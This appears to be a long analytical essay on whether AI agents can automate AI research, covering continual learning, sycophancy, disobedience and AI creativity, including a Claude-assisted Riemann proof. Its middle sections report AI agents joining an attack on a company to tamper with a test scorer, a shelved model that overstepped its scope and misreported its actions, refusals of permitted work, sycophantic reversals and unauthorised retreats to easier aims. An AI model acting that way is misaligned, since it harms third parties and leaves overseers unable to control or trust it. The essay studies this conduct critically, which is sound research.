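In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel replies that reinforcement learning needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Coding is grindable, but online shopping isn't, because Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites for models to practise on, and Patel expects computer use to improve a lot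 once models can build these themselves. But nobody can rerun an election or the first five years of a company a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. To learn from events like these, a system has to learn a lot from each one.

Some parts of AI research are easier for an agent to practise than others. An agent can repeat a five-minute training run on one graphics processor many times, but a company can't repeat a run that occupies a whole data centre for months. Lessons that only appear at the largest scale are therefore the hardest for a model to learn by practice.

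### What an agent forgets

The network normally stays fixed after release, so what an agent learns on the job exists only in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Longer windows require more computation because the model has to compare each new token with the earlier ones. When the window fills up, the harness usually compacts its contents into a summary, and the agent loses any details the summary omits.

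In our arithmetic study, a summary might record that the number of sums per step was halved but leave out the crash that led to the change. Weeks later, another copy might double the number to save time and crash the run again. In a real case from Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. OpenAI also acknowledges that a summary can omit why a fix failed or how a component behaves.

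Patel's bigger worry is about skills that nobody can write down. He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written advice to the next student, who also gets one attempt. However good the advice becomes, nobody will learn to play. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a paragraph himself, and the improvement was gone by the next session. His human editors kept getting better because they noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked.

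Patel also describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because her lab prepares slides in its own way and next week's small task will be different. Employers value people partly because nobody has to build a training program for every such task.

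In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who later released autoresearch, said that AGI was still a decade away, partly because AI lacked continual learning. He told Patel that the problems were "tractable" but difficult. In June 2025, Patel had put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a human by 2032.

Playing the saxophone is a slightly unfair comparison with AI research, because it is a physical skill and most AI research is done in text, code and numbers. Patel himself says that summaries work better in software engineering than elsewhere. But researchers also have skills they would struggle to write down, such as recognising from the shape of an error curve that a training run is about to go wrong.

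### Notes, search and retraining

One way around the problem is a larger context window. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their salary, so perhaps a model could keep six months of experience in its context. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, only around three times the length of the longest texts in OpenAI's published tests. In one of these tests, where the model has to find a particular item among eight similar ones, Astra scored 96.3% on texts of half a million to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

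This is a large improvement at finding information, but it doesn't show that a model can notice a lesson spread over hundreds of separate failures when none of them states it. Patel adds that a context can't keep growing forever, and that people compress their experience, which probably helps them generalise from it.

Notes and a searchable history are a more direct way to preserve what summaries lose. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. In the arithmetic study, this would let a copy find the crash, provided that it searched for it. OpenAI introduced the feature as experimental in September and did not report how much it helps. The closest measurement is Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its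 earlier reasoning, but those games are much shorter than a research project.

Memory can also hinder an agent. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory system for routinely bringing up irrelevant facts, such as the user's job search in an answer about fruit flies. This is harmless in a chat, but in a research project an irrelevant or outdated note could send a copy in the wrong direction for days.

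Retraining would come closest to how people learn on the job. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers could retrain a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, argued that people learn at work in a similar way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought models judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each example, but that both were differences of degree and were shrinking. He also guessed that ordinary retraining with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for models to handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

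Zhang and colleagues' results with a small model give this idea some support, but that model trained on a larger model's runs, so it learned by imitating a stronger model and not from its own mistakes. Retraining can also damage skills a model already had, and a company that trains one shared model on its customers' work has to prevent it from revealing one customer's secrets to another. If developers solve these problems, the benefit could be huge, because whatever one copy learned could pass to all the others. Patel says AI companies currently use 30–50% of their computation to run models for users, and almost none of this work improves the models.

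Notes and search are therefore good substitutes for remembering facts and decisions. For learning skills, the best evidence that any method works still comes from small experiments and from learning within a single session.

### Unreliable reasoning

Gary Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks do well on cases close to their training examples and fail unpredictably on unusual ones. Training on more data makes fewer cases unusual, but in his view it doesn't remove the fault. He would combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. Hassabis makes a milder version of this criticism. He says models can solve hard mathematics problems and still make elementary logical mistakes, but he expects researchers to fix this.

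Astra's scores vary widely between tests. It solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, and completed only 40.9% of OpenAI's internal data science tasks. There are no human scores for comparison, so some of this difference may only mean that the data science tasks are harder to complete. Even so, Astra's mathematics score doesn't show that it can work reliably with a data set unsupervised.

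OpenAI reports that Astra is a third as likely as Sol to misstate what it can do, and less likely to lose track of the original request when a user adds something halfway through. These results come from the company's own tests, and a drop in known kinds of error doesn't refute Marcus, who is concerned about unusual cases that nobody thought to test. His theory would be easier to assess if it predicted how rare such failures could become. An automated researcher could tolerate some of them because it can run its code and repeat its experiments, but it could still make reasoning mistakes that no test catches.

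### Which gaps matter for AI research

Patel has changed his mind about whether AI research needs human-like learning. In December 2025, he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to give machines that ability. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By November 2026, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

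Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that models still lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But his view of research had changed. After watching AI solve famous problems in mathematics, he came to believe that AI research, like mathematics, consists largely of problems with checkable answers, which reward persistence and wide knowledge. Even progress towards human-like learning might be measurable, for instance by how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen.

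I think he was right to give up the December argument, because researchers can build an ability they lack, just as people who can't fly design aircraft. Greenblatt had already predicted in June 2025 that AI would automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning on the job. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argued that if an automated researcher found a way to learn as efficiently as a brain does, companies would already have the computers to train something far beyond any human.

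But Patel's new position depends on agents being able to sustain a long project. A person who has spent four months failing to stabilise a training method has a sense of which failures were bad luck and which pointed to a deeper fault. An agent could have a perfect record of every attempt and still not learn this from it. The objection that agents don't learn on the job is strongest here, even for someone who thinks an AI researcher doesn't need to learn the saxophone or a person's taste in video clips.

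LeCun's objection matters much less for research done on computers, and he grants that language models are good at code and mathematics. An agent could write and train a world model without having one itself. It would need help with experiments on real robots, but perhaps not for long. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. However, his median date for full automation is 2040.

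The table puts the abilities that AI research needs most at the top. The answers about research are judgements, since nobody has automated the whole research cycle.

| Missing ability | Does AI research need it? | Does AGI need it? | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent reasoning | Yes, especially where no test would catch a mistake | Yes, on most definitions | Running code, repeating experiments, independent checks |
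| Learning from months of a project's failures | Probably, for long or expensive projects | Yes for Hassabis; Brockman doesn't mind how a system stores what it learns | Notes and searchable history; retraining in future |
| Remembering details and decisions | Yes | Yes for Hassabis | Long contexts and search, which already work fairly well |
| Learning a skill from a few examples | Partly; small experiments are cheap to repeat, but the largest training runs aren't | Yes for Chollet; less clear for definitions that only count results | Large amounts of practice before release |
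| Learning one employer's preferences | Only a little | Yes, if AGI must replace ordinary staff | Written instructions and examples |
| Predicting the physical world | Hardly, outside robotics and video | Yes for LeCun | Simulators and separate world models |
| Physical skill | Hardly, outside robotics | Not under *Levels of AGI*; yes for the Coffee Test | People or remotely operated robots |

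## Does AI research require disobedience or self-chosen goals?

Deutsch says that a general intelligence must be able to disobey, but people use "disobedience" to mean several things. Suppose a manager assigns a researcher the arithmetic study, with a limit of ten training runs. If she secretly uses twenty, she has broken an instruction. If she says the study is a waste of money and won't do it, she has refused a task. If she does the study and concludes that the textbook account of how networks learn is wrong, she has rejected an accepted idea, which her manager may welcome.

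"Agency" is ambiguous too. It can mean pursuing a given goal flexibly, by planning and getting around obstacles, or choosing the goal. A builder who works out how to put a house on a difficult site shows a lot of agency in the first sense, even though someone else decided to build it.

Language-model agents can already be very good at pursuing a goal that a person has chosen for them. The physicist Matt von Hippel dared AI companies to impress him with a "nine-loop" calculation, an extremely precise one, in a simplified theory of particle physics. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic employees did it with Claude Fable 5.1 for about $100, using prompts such as "keep going".

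### Breaking the rules to reach a goal

Agents have disobeyed instructions. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted the solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

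In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in how it reported its actions to users. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to overstep "in pursuit of a task".

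Deutsch uses "disobedience" to mean that a thinker can question whether a goal is worth pursuing. These agents broke the limits on how they could reach a goal but kept the goal itself, like a pupil who steals the exam answers because he still wants a good mark. Deutsch could even say that an agent that breaks rules to get a higher score is obeying its training.

The breaches are still good evidence against the claim that these systems only do as they are told. Nobody told the agents to attack a company. Developers reward a model for high scores and also give it instructions. When the two conflict, the model may pursue the score. Greenblatt also reports that agents recruited others to give up their own runs for the benefit of the group. This is a little closer to choosing a goal, since nobody had assigned the agents to a group, but the group was trying to beat the test.

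It would matter for research if a model had to be willing to overstep its permitted scope to be persistent. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the shelved model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain finds it difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

But OpenAI's figures for the previous generation suggest that developers can make models overstep less without making them less capable. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra also scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a command line, compared with Sol's 22.4%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that obedience improves ability.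 The tasks in both tests also came with set goals.

### Refusing a task

Models also refuse tasks, often because their developers want them to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, won't write code that demonstrates how to exploit a software vulnerability. Refusals can also be faults. One user quoted by thezvi complained that GPT-6.2 Astra refused some of his requests when he used it for mathematics, until an update fixed the problem.

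We can't learn much about research from either kind of refusal, because in neither case did the model find something wrong with the task. A useful research assistant would refuse to prove a theorem because it is false, which requires being willing to tell the person who asked that they are mistaken.

### Wolf's yes-men

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in 2025 that language models lack this willingness. He was responding to Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could make a century of scientific discoveries in five to ten years. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf wrote that current trends would instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

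He argues from his own career. He was an excellent student who could guess what the examiners would ask, and he was shocked to become a mediocre researcher. He found it very hard to question what he had learned, and he suspects this was partly *because* he was good at school. Tests such as FrontierMath resemble the exams he did well in, since their questions have definite answers that somebody already knows. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when nearly everything he could have read contradicted this.

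Wolf applies the same standard to move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo that people often cite as evidence of machine creativity. He calls it a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go, whereas an Einstein would have invented the game. Fortune (2025) reports that he repeated the comparison that June and said that the scientific equivalent of inventing Go is asking truly original questions.

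Wolf's two main examples involve different abilities, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Copernicus had to reject an accepted idea to give a new answer to an old question, how the planets move. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes. They saw that a known mechanism could serve a new purpose, which is closer to choosing a new goal, and they didn't have to show that anyone was wrong about bacteria.

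Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suggest that models might be yes-men partly because developers train them on people's preferences between answers. Bisht and colleagues argue that this training makes the models' output less varied and pushes it towards the consensus. If so, part of the cause is a stage of training that developers could change.

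### How readily models give in

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how often models give in to a user. They replayed conversations with eleven models about 760,000 times. In each, a model had answered a question, and the user then either disagreed or just asked for the answer again. The difference between the two cases shows how much the disagreement changed the model's answers.

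A model that rarely changes its answers under one kind of pressure may change them often under another. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini was 38 percentage points more likely to change its verdict when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and Claude Sonnet 5 was about 25 points more likely. Claude Opus 5 didn't move. The order of the models changed when the user mildly challenged the answer without giving an opinion. GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5 then moved by less than five points, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 22.

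Changing an answer isn't always a fault. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation. Under four of the six polite forms of pressure, it showed new working in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pressure, and most of the replies with working ended up right. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any working, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A single score for how often models change their answers would make both look sycophantic, even though Sonnet 4.6 was often rechecking its work, as a good researcher does when a colleague objects.

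*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models reversed between 13% and 27.5% of their initially correct judgements when users made false counterclaims. Some of those models, such as OpenAI's o3, are old. But the problem could be worse in a system that hands work to copies of itself, because a lead copy might pass a mistaken view on to every copy that defers to it.

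The closest test to research is BrokenArXiv, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Its designers take a claim from the abstract of a recent mathematics paper, alter it to make it false, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it says the claim is false or says it can't prove it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 4.5% of the time, although it correctly answered 58% of a separate set of research-level questions. Opus could evidently do a lot of hard mathematics and still accept a false premise, much as Wolf would expect. GPT-5.4 passed 37.7% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.5, passed 71.7%, so the weakness varies a lot between models and can shrink quickly. All three models predate GPT-6 Astra.

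These tests measure deference to a user, but Wolf is mainly worried about deference to consensus. A model may reject a user's mistake because it contradicts the textbooks. Copernicus's opponents weren't sycophants either, and many of them never changed their minds. Testing Wolf's claim would require cases in which the textbooks are wrong and the model has data that show it.

### Which stages need a self-chosen goal?

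A researcher can overturn an accepted idea without leaving her assigned project. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied how to spend a fixed amount of computation on training a language model, and concluded that most of any increase should go into making the network bigger. In 2022, a team at DeepMind studied the same question and found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the network. An agent assigned to this question could have made the same discovery. It would have needed to doubt the accepted answer, but not to choose its own goal.

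Two of the six stages of AI research, writing the code and running the experiment, only require an agent to pursue a given goal flexibly. Designing the experiment and interpreting the results also require it to doubt accepted ideas, because an agent that always trusts the textbook will explain away any result that contradicts it. Only the remaining two stages, choosing the question and deciding what to do next, might require an agent to choose its own goal.

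Even there, as with Deutsch's machine of 1900, it may only need to choose subgoals. If a company asks an agent to make training cheaper, the agent can study the order of the training data for a week, then switch to something else, without disobeying. If the company had told it to test easy sums first, it would have to depart from its instructions to make the same switch. So how much disobedience research requires depends heavily on how broad the assignment is.

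Someone still has to choose the broad goal, and at OpenAI people choose much more than that. But if a company told its agents only to "make training cheaper" and left every later decision to them, it would have automated nearly all of the research, and the agents wouldn't need ultimate goals of their own.

### Dropping the assigned question

Deutsch's side can reply that important work often begins when someone drops the question they were given. Around 1930, Bell Labs asked the engineer Karl Jansky to find out what was causing static on transatlantic radio calls. He reported in 1933 that some of it came from the Milky Way. He founded radio astronomy while doing what his employer wanted, but studying the galaxy was a new question and of little use to a telephone company. Bell Labs moved him to other work, and Grote Reber, a radio engineer who built a dish in his backyard, took the next big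 step.

An agent that needs permission to change its question has the same problem as Jansky. A new question may look pointless to everyone except the person who has spent months with the data, so a manager will sometimes reject a good one. This is a drawback of obedience, but a company could avoid much of it by giving its agents a budget for their own projects, as some employers do for people. The agents could then follow up a discovery like Jansky's without disobeying anyone.

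So far, agents have often used that freedom badly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) lists unauthorised switches to easier comparisons and narrower aims among the recurring faults of research agents. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents began with many creative hypotheses but became less ambitious under criticism. When reviewers found a central flaw, the agents tended to fix minor points, add qualifications or retreat to a weaker claim. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that agents' ideas stayed closer to the papers they started from than later human work did, even though the agents had been asked for something new. So when today's agents leave the assigned question, they are more likely to be avoiding difficulty than following up a discovery.

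Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents more freedom but made them stick to their choices. They took the main questions from three recent AI papers, hid the papers' findings and cut off web access. Six agents then chose their own lines of research within each question. Each had to commit to its line for a fixed period, and a supervising agent allowed changes only in exceptional cases. The agents also had to stop regularly and consider whether their work would interest human researchers.

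This system, called Station, rediscovered 62.7% of the hidden findings on average, compared with about 14–21% for the existing research systems that Du and Chung tested. When they removed both the supervision and the regular reflection, Station's score on one of the questions fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Agents therefore seem to do better when they choose a direction and can't easily abandon it, at least when the alternative is usually something easier.

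The result doesn't refute the Jansky argument, because Du and Chung scored agents on whether they found what the original papers had found. An agent that noticed and pursued a better question would have got no credit.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A better experiment would give that credit. Wolf suggests testing models on discoveries too recent for them to know about, and researchers could build assignments from these. The original question would be a good one in half of the assignments, while in the other half it would rest on a false assumption, or the data would contain signs of something more important, like Jansky's static.

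Copies of the same agent would then work with the same amount of computation but under different rules. Some would have to stay on the assigned question, some could ask a manager for permission to change it, and others could change it whenever they liked. Experts who didn't know which rule applied would judge how important each result was, whether or not it answered the original question.

If obedience holds research back, agents that are free to change their assignment should do clearly better than those that have to ask, and they should gain more by leaving misleading assignments than they lose by leaving good ones. If asking for permission works just as well, research requires agents that can recognise a better question, but it doesn't require disobedience. If the agents that keep to their assignment do best, it may only mean that current models are bad at choosing questions, so researchers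 would have to repeat the test as models improve.

Deutsch's deeper claim is that a mind can't be both obedient and creative. Developers could test this by training two versions of one model, one of which learns never to leave its assignment, and giving both data that contradict a widely accepted idea. The project would give neither version a reason to change the question. If the obedient version is worse at noticing that the idea is wrong, then obedience does damage creativity, at least in language models. If it does just as well, a company could have AI researchers that overturn theories and still work on whatever they're assigned.

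## Can these systems produce new ideas?

A researcher who stays on task still needs ideas for carrying it out. Whether language-model agents can produce new ideas depends partly on what people mean by creativity. The best-known classification comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguished three kinds of creativity in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*.

Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, such as applying a method from one field to a problem in another. Exploring means finding something nobody has found within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening. Transforming means changing the rules so that people can have thoughts the old rules excluded. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new kinds of geometry. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from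 ideas that are new to everyone, which are the kind research needs.

Deutsch's explanatory creativity doesn't match any one of Boden's kinds. Darwin combined what he knew about animal breeding with Malthus's account of overpopulation, and the result explained a great deal. Someone who invents a board game creates new rules but explains nothing. So a model could do well by Boden's standards and still lack the explanatory creativity Deutsch describes.

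### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that language models can have new ideas comes from mathematics. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann was studying how many prime numbers there are below a given number. He used the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers, those with a real and an imaginary part. Riemann thought it very likely that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

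The positions of these zeros determine how far the actual number of primes differs from the estimate. For example, the usual estimate for the number of primes up to a trillion is about 37.6 billion, which is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. The square root of a trillion is a million. Yates notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that follow if the hypothesis is true.

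Anthropic had already tried its models on the Riemann hypothesis. In August, a person asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where Riemann thought, up from 41.6%. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic said it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

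Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website saying he believed he had discovered a proof "working with Claude". He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, but no readable version. He wrote that a conventional write-up exceeded 250,000 pages, then admitted a few days later that this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

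Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive. Anyone with enough computing power could check the result independently by running the code.

### What the computers checked

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Claude may make up a step, but the kernel will reject it just as it would an honest mistake. The two main remaining risks are that the kernel could have a bug, or that the code could prove a different statement that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis.

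The people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of formalised mathematics, looked into both. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. They had run it through several kernels, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different programmers wrote versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

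The other risk was that the formal theorem might not state the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, written before anyone had a proof, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few of his extra checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the completed ones had found an error.

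The proof also covers Riemann's hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require that a solution be published, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it, so the listing gives no particular reason to doubt the proof. The open questions are which of the two collaborators had the ideas and whether anybody understands those ideas.

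### Whose ideas were they?

Alpöge built on a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. Roughly, he constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so several times over, in the sense in which *x*² has a double zero at 0. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If each of *N* solutions is a zero *m* times over, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so

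*N* ≤ *d*/*m*.

The more repeats he could force, the tighter the limit became. He forced them using derivatives, the basic tool of calculus, which have no equivalent for the whole numbers.

The new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of "theta lifts", an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

Accounts of Alpöge's note differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length, the square root of *X*, where *X* is the size of the sum the proof has to bound. Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain as well, and reports that Alpöge expects this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

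All three credit Claude with the length of the chain, which was probably a large contribution. If *X* is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts, and few people would think of trying one that long.

Alpöge admits that his testimony has limits. He isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and he based his description of them on a machine-written summary that he says "might make zero sense". Claude also compiled his timeline, which covers 6 October to 16 November. The main evidence about who had which idea is therefore Alpöge's account, which relies partly on Claude. Full logs of their conversations would be better evidence. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published material doesn't include a procedure others could follow to repeat the work.

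It is clear at least that neither worked alone. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he directed the search towards certain methods. But he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he would have little reason as a mathematician to give away credit for the most famous result of his life. (As an Anthropic employee, he has rather more.)

In Boden's terms, replacing Stepanov's repeats with theta lifts looks like combining, since both already existed. Making the chain so long looks more like exploring. The proof doesn't seem to have transformed number theory so far. Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment". A transformation might be a new definition that makes the proof short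 and obvious, and either a person or a model could find it by studying the 17 million lines.

Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. Wolf's complaint about that move applies here too, because Riemann asked the question and Claude only helped to answer it. But the comparison undersells the proof. Go allows at most 361 moves in any position, while Lean lets a mathematician introduce any definition she likes. She can therefore invent concepts without breaking the rules, which makes exploring and transforming hard to tell apart in such a system.

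### A proof that nobody had read

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) object to calling the result a triumph. They point out that a proof has traditionally been something one mathematician can explain to another. A reader can check it herself, at least in principle, without having to trust anyone, and she also learns why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI should lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof, and that they should want insight as well as certainty.

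Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, had much the same reaction. In the week after the announcement, he said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

The objection's point about trust is fairly weak. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on each other for results outside their specialities, and that readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Several independent kernels probably check proofs more reliably than two tired referees.

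The part about insight is much stronger, but it applied less well within ten days of the code's release. McBurnett lists what people had done with the proof by 30 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut it to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page explanation, then a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola, at Arizona State, produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to further families of functions, though its result depends for now on three published theorems that it hasn't formalised.

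People extended the proof within days, so it evidently contains an idea they can use. A proof that was only an enormous list of cases would have been much harder to shorten and extend. This still isn't the understanding that De Toffoli and Duede want. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, calls AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because models explain trivial steps at length and cover the interesting ones too quickly.

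The objection also conflates two reasons a reader may gain no insight from a proof. The proof may contain no insight, or it may contain a good idea buried under millions of lines of clutter. Only the first would count against Claude's creativity, since it would be strange to call an idea creative only after someone had tidied up the proof.

Deutsch accepted a test in which a model solves quantum gravity and can explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. The Riemann case doesn't meet this test, because Alpöge chose the problem, years before Claude existed. Claude helped to solve a problem of similar fame, though in mathematics and with an expert's guidance, and its own summary may or may not be a good explanation of how it was solved. The August result comes a little closer, because nobody had asked for a better estimate of how many zeros lie on the line. But Anthropic calls that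 estimate an "unintended byproduct" of the original request, which suggests that Claude didn't choose to pursue it.

### Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's manuscripts

The Riemann proof came after several other AI results in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede report that in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers showing that certain equations for fluids can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November, Hindustan Times still listed the Poincaré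 conjecture as the only solved problem among the seven Millennium Prize problems, so OpenAI's solution had no official recognition.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to assign credit when people and models work on the same problem at the same time. Mathematicians have begun to use Lean to establish who was first. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow.

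In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many of them include Lean proofs, and TNW reported that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, though he doesn't claim to have understood them. The formal proofs are therefore fairly reliable, but people still have to read the rest. The 722 manuscripts are good evidence that the model is productive, but correct theorems can be mostly routine, and specialists in each field are needed to pick out the new ideas.

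### Ideas for AI research

Testing ideas in AI research is harder, so most experiments ask experts to judge them. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the first large comparison of human and AI proposals, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 specialists in language processing $300 each to write a research proposal within ten days, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best. An agent built on Claude 3.5, which is now very old, also wrote proposals. Another 79 experts reviewed all the proposals without knowing which ones the agent had written.

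t3n's *KI-Agent gewinnt Ideenwettbewerb* reports that the reviewers found the agent's ideas more exciting and slightly better overall, but less feasible. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), experts in the same study judged the model's ideas more novel than human ones. The agent had generated 4,000 candidate ideas on a topic to get these, but only about 200 were useful, and many of the rest repeated each other.

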